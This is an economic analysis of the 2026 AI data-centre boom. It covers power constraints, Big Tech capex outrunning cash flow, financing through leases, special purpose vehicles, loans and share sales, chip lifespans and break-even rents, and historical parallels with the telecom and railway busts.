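The 41% overstates what the elections are likely to stop. Developers would never have built much of that capacity anyway, as the Texas queue shows. The outgoing Texas governor, Greg Abbott, had also paused grid approvals in August and state permits in September, before the vote. The new governors promised pauses and conditions, not permanent bans, and Republicans still control at least one legislative chamber in each of Texas and Ohio. The elections are less likely to affect the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction.

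The change matters most for on-site gas, because it gives states control over the way developers have avoided waiting for the grid. A gas plant needs an air permit, often from an office that answers to the governor. In the nine states, projects that include on-site gas plants have 56.1 gigawatts of planned capacity, 45 gigawatts of it in Texas. OpenAI was still waiting for the permit for the gas plants at its New Mexico campus when the state's voters chose a governor who has promised stricter standards. Developers could move to states such as Oklahoma or Florida, where candidates who wanted moratoriums lost, but would have to join a new queue there.

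### Reports of idle chips

If power were already the tightest limit, companies would own chips they could not switch on. The best-known report of this comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in an interview that the company's problem was not a shortage of AI chips (ruima, 2025, *AI's bottleneck is power*). His remark is good evidence about one company in late 2025, but it doesn't show how many chips stood idle or for how long.

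In another common example, two finished data centres in Silicon Valley stood empty because the equipment to power them was unavailable, according to a Bloomberg report cited by rokosbas in *The Real AI Bottleneck*. The delay was real, but the report doesn't say that anyone had bought chips for the buildings.

Indirect evidence suggests that data centres have kept up with the supply of AI chips, though no public count confirms it. Chip buyers bid up the price of memory through most of 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if their warehouses were full of unused chips. TSMC's own checks also found data centres ready for its chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, but it calculated this from chip sales, so the estimate would be the same if some of the chips were in storage. High rents don't settle the question either,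 because a shortage of chips or of powered buildings would raise them.

### Whether power is the first limit

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* judges sites by "speed-to-power", or how soon they can get electricity for their chips, and warns of a severe near-term supply crunch. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, because developers who can afford the chips can afford the power. The 2026 record supports Ostrovsky's view for the largest developers. The largest site's computing capacity roughly tripled between December 2025 and November 2026, and shortages of memory and packaging limited the number of chips more than power did. Power mainly affected where companies built and how much gas they burned.

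The years after 2027 are less certain. In mid-2026 the world had about 36 gigawatts of AI capacity in use or awaiting installation, of which about 27 were in the United States if it still had three-quarters of the total. Finishing the 56.7 gigawatts under construction would roughly triple the US total. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improving 1.4-fold, the need for electricity grows about 1.8-fold a year and triples in a little under two years.

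Sites already under construction could support the present pace of growth in AI computing power until about mid-2028, if builders finish them on time and they are used only for AI. Some will be used for ordinary computing, so the date is probably earlier. A one-year pause in construction in Texas, Ohio and Georgia would have little effect on the supply of computing power in 2027 but could noticeably slow its growth in 2028 and 2029.

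## Whether the money will last

Builders will finish the data centres now under construction only if someone keeps paying for them. Until 2025 the largest owners paid mostly from the profits of their older businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping. In 2026 their spending exceeded those profits, and they turned to lenders, landlords, suppliers and new shareholders for the rest.

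Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their October forecasts for 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion, as Fitzgerald calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

Analysts underestimated how fast spending would grow. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). They now expect growth to nearly stop after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives forecasts of $777 billion for 2026, about $1.1 trillion for 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion for each year after that to 2030.

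If those forecasts are right, growth in computing power will slow sharply even without a crash, because only better chips would increase how much compute buyers add each year. But the forecasts rose by half in six months, so they are a poor guide to 2028.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before it invests, and free cash flow is what remains after the company has paid for buildings and equipment. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the four companies and Oracle, starting from the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Their operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and their capex about 70%. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving free cash flow negative.

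It did. The five companies spent $230 billion in that quarter and took in $199 billion, according to a Binance Research count in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). The companies' own results give almost the same shortfall:

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026, $ billion | When Epoch AI expected capex to overtake cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 | around mid-2026 |
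| Alphabet | −9.1 | early 2027 |
| Oracle (June to August) | −5.4 | already had |
| Meta | −2.1 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | −31.5 | third quarter of 2026 |

Alphabet and Meta ran short of cash earlier than their trends implied. Cai and Sriram (2026) report in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* that the second quarter of 2026 was Alphabet's first with negative cash flow in 22 years as a public company. Some of its third-quarter shortfall was temporary, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. Without the fine, it would still have been about $4 billion short. Amazon usually collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so its third-quarter figure exaggerates the problem. Its outflow over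 twelve months was $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026).

All five companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. Amazon even reported its highest operating margin ever. But the equipment bought in 2026 will reduce reported profits for years, and S&P Global Ratings does not expect the largest builders' cash flow to recover until 2029.

### The commitments already signed

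These companies cannot quickly cut their spending because they have already committed to so much of it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that by late October 2026 Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments by the five. About $1.9 trillion is for equipment, energy and other orders, and $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not begun. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. A similar count in July, which left out Oracle, came to $2.4 trillion.

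The total includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as content licences and Meta's consumer devices, and excludes existing debts and leases already in force, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some of the leases in the total run for 30 years, so dividing it by a year's capex would give a misleading idea of how soon the money is due.

Customers have signed contracts to spend $561 billion with Google Cloud, $677 billion with Microsoft and $664 billion with Oracle, or $1.9 trillion altogether. The cloud companies will receive this money only if their customers can pay, and OpenAI needs investors' help to meet its commitments. Meta has less protection than the cloud companies, because it earns its return on AI mainly through better advertising.

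### Who supplies the money, and who would lose it

In October 2025 Morgan Stanley expected large technology companies to spend about $3 trillion on data centres by the end of 2028 and to pay for roughly half of it from their own cash flow (Singh, 2025, *Meta set to raise $25 bn in its biggest-ever bond sale*). Less than a year later, an analyst at J.P. Morgan expected cash flow to cover only about a quarter of AI data-centre spending from 2026 to 2030. He expected $1.5 trillion to come from cash flow, $2.5 trillion from credit markets, $500 billion from new shares, and $1.4 trillion from governments and less common private deals (Barron's article carried by Mint, 2026).

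The source of the money determines who loses first if the demand for computing disappoints:

| Source | Recent example | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | Microsoft's capex | The company's shareholders |
| Bonds | Amazon borrowed $48.1 billion in one quarter | The company's shareholders, then bondholders if it cannot repay |
| Leases | Oracle has $260 billion that have not begun | The tenant, which must pay for space it does not need |
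| Private credit | Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's chips | The lenders or a guarantor, once the tenant stops paying |
| Supplier finance | Nvidia plans to provide OpenAI with up to $100 billion | The supplier, which also loses future sales |
| Share sales | Meta is raising up to $97.5 billion | Old and new shareholders |

The five companies have already cut most of their payouts to shareholders, so further cuts would free up little more cash. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that they cut purchases of their own shares by 83% in the first nine months of 2026, to $13.6 billion. Dividends and share purchases together took 9.3% of their operating cash flow, down from 27.4% a year earlier.

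Companies and special-purpose borrowers had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds by mid-October, around 90% more than in all of 2025. Most of the largest companies can carry a lot of debt. Meta, for example, had $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, slightly more than its long-term debt. Oracle is in a weaker position. Its borrowings were about 4.4 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or 5.7 times including the leases already on its balance sheet, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

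**Leases.** A company generally does not record a lease as a liability until it can use the building. By August the five companies had signed leases worth $1.09 trillion that had not begun, nearly four times the lease liabilities on their balance sheets. The companies disclose these leases in the notes to their accounts. Adding the total to their debt would overstate what they owe, because it counts distant payments in full. At 6% interest, a rent payment of $100 due in 20 years is worth about $31 today.

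Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and the company has warned that their terms may not match its customer contracts. If customers leave before a lease ends, Oracle will still owe the rent.

Investment funds and insurers lend directly to many AI projects, a practice known as private credit. They often lend through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one deal. A vehicle called Beignet Investor raised about $27 billion of debt and $3 billion of equity to build Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of the project, and Blue Owl Capital and other investment firms own the rest. Meta will rent the site and will be liable for the debt if it does not renew the lease, so it keeps much of the risk even though Beignet borrowed the money.

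SpaceX is using a similar method for chips. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy AI servers and lease them to SpaceX, which will repay about $40 billion of principal, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026).

**Suppliers and customers.** Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have offered to buy up to $5 billion of Meta's new shares. That is about 5% of the planned sale, so Meta depends on them less than OpenAI depends on Nvidia. Oracle has a safer arrangement, in which customers pay in advance or supply their own chips, and so bear more of the risk that the capacity will be worth less than it cost. Advance payments covered $11.36 billion of the $28.5 billion Oracle spent in its latest quarter, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*.

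Companies never have to repay money they raise by selling new shares, so this is their safest source of funding, although it is the riskiest for investors. Alphabet announced sales of $84.75 billion in June, SpaceX raised $86 billion when it went public, and Oracle (2026) sold $20 billion of new shares. With Meta's plan and Anthropic's offering in November, the total comes to about $370 billion. J.P. Morgan's analyst had expected $500 billion of share sales through 2030. Companies are clearly turning to shareholders sooner than he expected, though the comparison is loose because SpaceX also builds rockets and Meta will not start selling $60 billion of its shares before 2027.

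### Anthropic's loans and share offering

A young company with little profit would normally have trouble borrowing tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Within months, the company and its partners had arranged nearly $50 billion in debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used these deals to test whether investors would lend against an AI company's future growth. They are a good test because lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose steeply.

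About $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A special purpose vehicle borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments then cover the interest and repay the loans, which come in three groups:

| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | First | Yes |
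| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom helps Google make the chips and profits when Anthropic uses more of them, so it agreed to cover up to $29 billion of losses for the A1 and A2 lenders. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while it owed the full $34.5 billion, and the used chips sold for only $12 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive that $12 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $18 billion they were owed. The B lenders would lose everything. The A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion. Actual losses would be smaller, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive.

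Five other vehicles borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that support, lenders to the Lake Mariner site in New York charged 7.75% interest, probably because construction could run late.

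Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Its best evidence is the B loans, whose lenders accepted the risk of Anthropic's failure without a guarantee. But those loans supplied only 13% of the money for the chips. Most of the rest depended on Broadcom's credit. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would have to pay just as its own AI sales were falling. Broadcom, Apollo and another investment firm, Blackstone, hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. At the cost of the first deal, that would take almost $700 billion, and nobody yet knows whether investors would accept guarantees on that scale.

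An article in The Information argues instead that capital, not computing power, is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 and require almost $7 trillion of investment. St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft warn that investors may have reached the limit of the risk they can take. They give this as the reason for their work on efficiency but do not test it.

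Anthropic has since raised far more from shareholders. On 19 November 2026 it raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest share offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares closed 17% higher that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in July, as Park reported. Terrats (2026) reports in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price.

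$81 billion would pay Anthropic's compute bill for about two years at the third-quarter rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter. By mid-2026 the company had committed to $265.6 billion of purchases, more than three times as much, so it still needs its revenue to grow. With the offering, though, shareholders would absorb more of any loss before lenders did.

### Paying back a $35 billion site

The life of the chips has a large effect on whether an AI data centre pays for itself. Take a site that costs $35 billion. As an illustration, suppose two-thirds of that buys chips and other equipment that last five years, and the rest buys buildings and power systems that last twenty:

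**$23.3 billion ÷ 5 + $11.7 billion ÷ 20 ≈ $5.2 billion a year**

If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost rises to $8.4 billion. The split is an assumption, but Alphabet's spending is close to it. In the third quarter, about 65% of its technical investment went on servers and networks and 35% on data centres.

Interest and electricity add to the cost. At the rates Anthropic's lenders charged, between 5.75% and 8.5%, interest on the full $35 billion would be $2 billion to $3 billion in the first year. If the site has a gigawatt of computing equipment, grid electricity would add about $0.6 billion. That would bring the first-year total to between $7.9 billion and $8.8 billion if the chips last five years, or between $11 billion and $11.9 billion if they last three.

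Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, equivalent to 480,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A site with that density that rents out its chips 80% of the time would cover these costs by charging $2.30 to $2.60 an hour per B200 if the chips last five years, or $3.30 to $3.50 if they last three.

The market price of $9.52 in late November was far above the break-even price, which explains why companies are still building. But the owner needs to earn the break-even price on average over the chip's whole life, and rents may fall a long way once supply catches up. Most large customers also pay less than the short-term price. The calculation leaves out staff, repairs and taxes, and $35 billion may be too low, since Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion.

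Barron's gives a much more optimistic figure of $40 billion in annual sales from a gigawatt that costs $40 billion to build. The 480,000 chips would earn that much only if customers rented all of them all year at the November price.

### How long chips stay useful

Alphabet estimates in its accounts that servers generally last six years. Assuming a longer life makes current profits look better. There is some market evidence from Oracle, which renewed every expiring lease on its AI chips or found new customers for them, at prices 20% higher on average than under the old contracts, according to ChannelNews' *Oracle : croissance de 30% au premier trimestre*. Rents for older chips also rose on the open market for most of 2026.

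All of this evidence comes from a period of shortage. Customers who could not get new chips paid more for old ones, and they may stop when new chips are plentiful.

An old chip can be worth running long after its rent has become too low to recover its purchase price. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100 in October, while the electricity to run it and its cooling and other equipment costs about 14 cents an hour. The owner would do better to leave it on until the rent had fallen by about 95%. But at a site with no spare power, a new chip could do several times as much work with the same electricity, so the owner may replace the old one much sooner. A working chip could therefore plausibly stay in use for six years, but lenders should not assume that it will earn today's rent for that long.

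### The scale of the boom

Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks rose from 0.7% of US GDP to 1.4% by the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Worldwide, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in May, or almost 1% of world output.

The boom has added less to the US economy than these figures suggest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, because most of the money pays for imports. He put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the accompanying stock market boom. Furman called the evidence of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If he is right, the US economy could withstand an end to construction fairly well, though a large fall in share prices would add to the damage.

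Barron's argues that the danger point is still years away. It found that US spending on earlier transformative technologies reached about 25% of a year's GDP before each boom collapsed. For AI, that share would be about $7.5 trillion, a total Barron's expects spending to reach in the early 2030s. This threshold is based on very few cases, and the figures for them are doubtful. Barron's counts $1.5 trillion of spending on internet infrastructure in the late 1990s, while Odlyzko estimated real investment in the US telecom bubble at about $150 billion, which would be less than 3% of a year's GDP.

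### The market falls of autumn 2026

By late August, shares in AI companies had already fallen 20% from their June peak. In October, investors began to punish companies spending more cash than they earned. Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported its first negative free cash flow in more than a decade. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) described its results as fairly strong at first glance. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day loss ever, partly because of disappointing advertising sales. Microsoft, the only one of the five with cash to spare, rose more than 5% after its results.

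In late October, the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology and other companies was on course to lose more than $2 trillion that month, a fall of over 5.8%, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). In early November, Taiwan's main share index had its largest fall ever in points, 3,737.67, which The Irish Times attributes to uncertainty about US policy on data centres after the midterm elections. Taiwan is especially exposed because TSMC makes most AI chips.

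The October falls did not persuade the companies to spend less. These are their forecasts of capex for 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 130 to 145 | 135 to 145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |

Microsoft lowered its forecast because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. Alphabet and Amazon said they would spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably reach $1 trillion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan."

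These forecasts date from before the fall in Taiwan, so they don't show how companies reacted to it. Anthropic's offering two weeks later is better evidence. Investors were still willing to put $81 billion into a company that spends heavily on compute. The next test will be the 2027 forecasts that companies publish with their results early in the year.

### What could stop the money

**Interest rates.** In August, yields on long-term US government bonds were near their highest since 2007. One extra percentage point would add $350 million, or about 4%, to the annual cost of the $35 billion site. Shortening the life of its chips from five years to three would raise the annual cost by the same amount as a rate increase of nearly nine percentage points. Higher rates could do more harm indirectly, by lowering share prices and giving lenders a good return on safer bonds.

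A company that uses a five-year loan to pay for a building that lasts twenty years will probably need to refinance in the fifth year. If lenders refuse, it may have to sell the building or stop work on others. Companies with the weakest credit would run into trouble first. After S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating in July, Oracle reported that most of its new AI contracts relied on customers' money or hardware. This suggests that a moderate credit squeeze would shift some spending to richer companies. A developer such as OpenAI, which spends more than it earns, has fewer alternatives if investors lose patience.

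If a state pauses construction, even temporarily, the borrower still owes interest while the building earns no rent. A year's interest on the $3.2 billion borrowed for Lake Mariner is about $250 million. Lenders might therefore avoid projects in states whose new governors have promised restrictions, or charge more to finance those projects.

**Disappointing revenue.** If their capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027, the four largest builders will have spent about $2.1 trillion from 2025 through 2027. About three-quarters of that is for AI, assuming the share St. Amant and colleagues cite for 2026 applies to all three years. With the same split between chips and buildings as at the $35 billion site, the AI chips and buildings will cost about $240 billion a year if chips last five years, and $380 billion if they last three. These figures exclude power, interest and staff, as well as everything that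 Oracle, SpaceX and smaller companies build.

The AI industry's current revenue, which Exponential View estimates at $345 billion a year, would cover the equipment cost if chips last five years but not if they last three. Even if revenue only doubled by the end of 2027, much slower growth than in the past year, it would comfortably exceed the cost on the five-year assumption. If other developers' sales stall as OpenAI's did in the autumn, the companies will still have to pay for what they have already ordered, and the easiest spending to cut will be the data centres planned for 2028 and later.

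## How far the telecom bust is a guide to AI

Telecom companies cut investment quickly once revenue fell short. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) puts capital expenditure by publicly traded US telecom service companies at $47 billion in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002, a fall of about 60% in two years. If the four largest AI builders spend $1 trillion in 2027 and then make the same percentage cut, their spending will fall to about $400 billion a year, roughly what they spent in 2025.

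The telecom bust had several causes, and AI shares only some of them:

| | Telecom networks, 1996 to 2001 | AI data centres, 2026 | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on demand | A false growth rate that few outsiders could check | Published revenue and chip rents, but unreliable token counts and order books | Partly |
| Capacity in use | Much fibre unused, prices falling for years | Rents rising until November | Not so far |
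| Technical progress | New equipment multiplied the capacity of old fibre | New chips replace old ones, though software gets more out of both | Partly |
| Life of the assets | Decades | Three to six years for chips, about twenty for buildings | No |
| Funding | Heavy borrowing, much of it by new companies | Mostly cash flow until 2025, now also debt, leases and new shares | Increasingly |
| Competing builders | More than a dozen networks | A few very large companies and their suppliers | Partly |

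### Demand, builders and lenders

Investors can check more about AI than they could about internet traffic. Rental prices for chips come from real transactions, and the largest builders publish audited accounts. The journalist Derek Thompson lost confidence in early 2026 that AI was a bubble because revenue was surging along with spending, which he considers rare in technology booms. But investors can't tell from present revenue how much customers will pay in 2029.

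Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, compared the revenue that investors needed in Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s with what the country could plausibly pay. Railways earned £6 million in 1845, a little over 1% of GDP. Odlyzko calculated that investors were implicitly counting on £60 million by about 1850, more than 10% of GDP and as much as all the country's taxes. Railway revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

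AI passes this test for now. The industry's revenue is already close to the yearly cost of the chips and buildings that the four largest builders are buying through 2027. That revenue equals only about 1% of US GDP, though it comes from customers worldwide. To cover ten times as much building, revenue would have to reach about a tenth of US GDP, the share that the railway investors wrongly expected. AI companies could earn that much only if their models did much of the work that people are now paid to do.

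Fewer and richer builders make bankruptcy less likely, but they don't prevent overbuilding. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, each company invests more than the technology's benefit to society justifies, because part of what it hopes to win would come from its rivals. The paper also warns about circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, according to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*.

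AI has come to resemble telecoms most closely in its funding, now that builders borrow so much. In January, BIS (2026) still judged the boom's risks to financial stability to be moderate. Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert at New York University, points out that losses on the dot-coms fell largely on their shareholders, according to Mint. But lenders and suppliers lost heavily on telecom networks, and they would also share any losses on AI data centres.

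### Old fibre and old chips

A carrier could raise the capacity of fibre already in the ground by replacing the equipment at its ends. That equipment improved 100-fold in four years, so fibre laid in 1998 could keep adding to the glut without any more digging. An AI chip's peak speed, by contrast, is fixed when it is made. An owner of H100s who wants the speed of B200s has to buy B200s, so the supply of AI computing cannot jump in the same way.

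Software narrows this difference. Microsoft roughly halved the number of chips it needed for one region's busiest hour by sorting requests by length. If improvements like that doubled every chip's output once a year, capacity would grow 16-fold in four years with no new chips. A 16-fold increase would have been enough to cause a glut in telecoms, where demand for transmission only quadrupled during the four years in which fibre capacity soared.

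They haven't done so in AI because use has been growing much faster, by between 6.7-fold and 10-fold a year. If that growth fell below twofold while software kept improving at the assumed rate, surplus capacity would build up even after companies stopped buying chips.

### What an AI bust would leave behind

Fibre can carry data for decades, but chips lose most of their value within a few years. The amount of computing power that outlasted a bust would depend on the age of the chips. The world's stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so about 62% of it is less than a year old (1 − 1 ÷ 2.6). If that growth continued until companies suddenly stopped buying chips altogether, the stock would shrink like this:

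| Years after purchases stop | Computing power left if chips last six years | If chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 85% |
| 2 | 98% | 62% |
| 3 | 94% | none |
| 4 | 85% | none |
| 5 | 62% | none |
| 6 | none | none |

A complete halt is unrealistic, since even telecom companies kept spending 40% of their peak amount. But the table shows how long the computing power would last if spending did stop. On the six-year assumption, developers would keep nearly all of it for three or four years and then lose most of it quickly.

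The buildings, substations and grid connections would remain. They account for about a third of a site's cost. A transformer or grid connection can take years to get, so a new owner could install chips there much sooner than on an empty field. Telecom carriers similarly reused their empty conduits. Long-lived assets can also become obsolete, as American canals did when railroads arrived. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) applies that example to today's language models.

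Internet traffic kept growing after the telecom crash because carriers had already built far more capacity than their customers needed. AI developers have no comparable reserve of computing power. Existing models would keep working through a bust, but developers have made better ones largely by using more computing power each year, so a halt in investment could slow progress in AI.

If investment stopped, the amount of spare computing power available to developers would depend on why it stopped. If customers had lost interest, many chips would stand idle, and any developer that still had money could rent them cheaply for research and training. The telecom bust resembled this case. If lenders had withdrawn while customers still wanted more, the chips would all be in use, and developers would have to choose between serving customers and building the next model.

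### Railways and electricity

The BIS compares the AI boom with several older ones in its 2026 annual report. Fortune (2026) names the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway bubble of the 1840s and the dot-com crash, and notes that each ended in a recession.

Britain's railway boom shows that building can continue for years after confidence has gone. Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 4,538 in 1846 and only 8 in 1850. Spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, after the wild speculation had ended. Share prices reached their lowest point in late 1849, but spending in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, because shareholders preferred to finish half-built lines for a small return rather than abandon them and get nothing.

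Railway dividends recovered slowly. Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, reports that ordinary railway shares paid average dividends of 1.83% in 1850 and only 3.06% in 1858. Promoters had promised 10%, and safe government bonds paid 3% to 3.5%.

AI companies with unfinished data centres would face a similar choice. If confidence collapsed in 2027, they might keep finishing sites into 2028 or 2029, though they could cancel chip orders and short rental contracts sooner.

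Two other British railway booms ended differently. One, in the mid-1830s, was about half the size of the famous boom of the 1840s. Share prices fell, but the lines did so well that within a few years people thought the boom had ended too early, and investors earned more than the market as a whole. That success encouraged them to invest in the 1840s boom.

By the 1860s, investors distrusted ordinary railway shares, so promoters raised money through debt and complicated deals that hid the risk. The finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866. Railway shares fell again in 1867, when investors discovered how bad the finances of many major railways were. Today's AI builders disclose their leases, but the growing use of guarantees and special purpose vehicles makes the 1860s a closer parallel to AI funding than the 1840s.

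American railroads borrowed heavily until 1873, when they offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy. EconoFact reports that many railroads went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and the depression that followed lasted until 1879, according to the investment firm Alhambra Partners.

Investors in electric lighting lost a lot of money in the late 1800s, although the technology lasted. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* quotes a history of the period by Alasdair Nairn, who found that the biggest lighting companies all changed hands when they ran short of cash. Electricity was also part of the 1920s boom, but the depression after 1929 had so many other causes that it is a poor guide to what happens when companies build too much of one technology.

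Tavis McCourt, a strategist at the investment bank Raymond James, argues in the Barron's article carried by Mint that such booms end only after an outside shock, such as a rise in interest rates or an earthquake. Past booms don't fit this well. The railroads of 1873 ran out of lenders, and telecom customers stopped buying when they noticed the glut. In the 1860s, interest rates rose high enough to hurt ordinary businesses, yet the railway boom continued.

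### Theories of technology bubbles

The best-known theory comes from the scholar Carlota Perez, who divides the past 250 years into five technological revolutions. Each begins with an installation phase, in which investors overspend on new infrastructure and usually cause a bubble. A crash follows, and then a golden age in which the rest of the economy puts the infrastructure to use. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," Perez said in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). The economist Randall Morck suggests that manias may benefit an economy as a whole by funding innovations that investors would otherwise neglect.

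Perez's theory is based on only five technological revolutions, and their dates are flexible. She regards AI as an extension of the information technology revolution that began in the 1970s, which already had a crash in 2000. Odlyzko thinks Britain's three railway booms in three decades raise doubts about theories of long cycles in general.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) showed that share prices could rise and then fall during a technological revolution even if investors are rational. At first, few companies use the new technology and nobody knows how productive it will be. If it fails, only those companies' shareholders lose, and they can limit the damage by owning other shares. Good news raises share prices, but it also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt everyone at once, so investors demand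 a higher return for holding the shares. Eventually this pushes prices down even though the technology is still improving.

Pástor and Veronesi found matching patterns in American railroad shares up to 1857 and internet shares up to 2002. In their theory, the bubble is visible only afterwards, and investors at the time could not have predicted the fall.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) reran the model with the original code. With the model's standard settings, a bubble appeared only if the decision whether to adopt the technology across the economy had to be made on one fixed date. When companies could choose their own time, prices rose steadily. The paper also found that the profitability of internet companies fell sharply along with their share prices, whereas the theory requires good news about profits while prices fall. AI companies'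 prices and profits rose together from October 2022 to December 2025.

AI share prices have since fallen while revenue kept rising, which looks more like the pattern Pástor and Veronesi described. The falls of 2026 also had simpler explanations, including negative cash flow and the midterm elections. But if their theory is right, a fall in AI shares does not necessarily mean the technology is failing.

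AI investment could also fall because the technology disappoints, whereas optical fibre worked as promised throughout the telecom bust. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which companies race to meet demand and overshoot, and each boom and bust tends to be larger than the last. But it acknowledges that earlier AI winters, periods when money for AI research dried up, had scientific causes as well as economic ones. AI developers have to keep making better models, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 shows how quickly customers can hold back when a new one disappoints them.

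### Whether 25% of GDP is the danger point

Barron's derived its threshold by comparing the total cost of each boom with one year's US GDP. It counts $2.5 billion of railroad spending by 1873 in an economy of about $10 billion, and $1.5 trillion of internet spending in an economy of $6 trillion. But US GDP was about $6 trillion in 1991 and nearly $10 trillion by 1999. Using the 1999 figure lowers internet spending from 25% of GDP to about 15%.

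Other measures give very different results:

| Boom | Investment as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|
| US railroads to 1873, by Barron's figures | 25% |
| British railways, 1840s and 1860s, by Odlyzko's | 15% to 20% each |
| US internet infrastructure, by Barron's, with GDP corrected | about 15% |
| US telecom service companies, 1996 to 2000 | about 4.5% |
| AI from 2024 to August 2026, by Barron's | about 4% |

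The 4.5% figure is based on total telecom spending of about $457 billion over the five years, assuming that annual spending rose evenly from $47 billion to $121 billion. That total includes ordinary telephone investment, so the boom itself was smaller. The AI figure is based on the amounts Barron's lists for chips, power, construction and networks, which add up to $1.15 trillion.

The booms therefore ended at about 5% to 25% of GDP, equivalent to $1.4 trillion to $7.5 trillion in today's US economy of about $30 trillion. That range is far too wide to support Barron's conclusion that the danger is years away. The British totals also include money spent after investors had lost enthusiasm, so nobody could have used them as a warning at the time.

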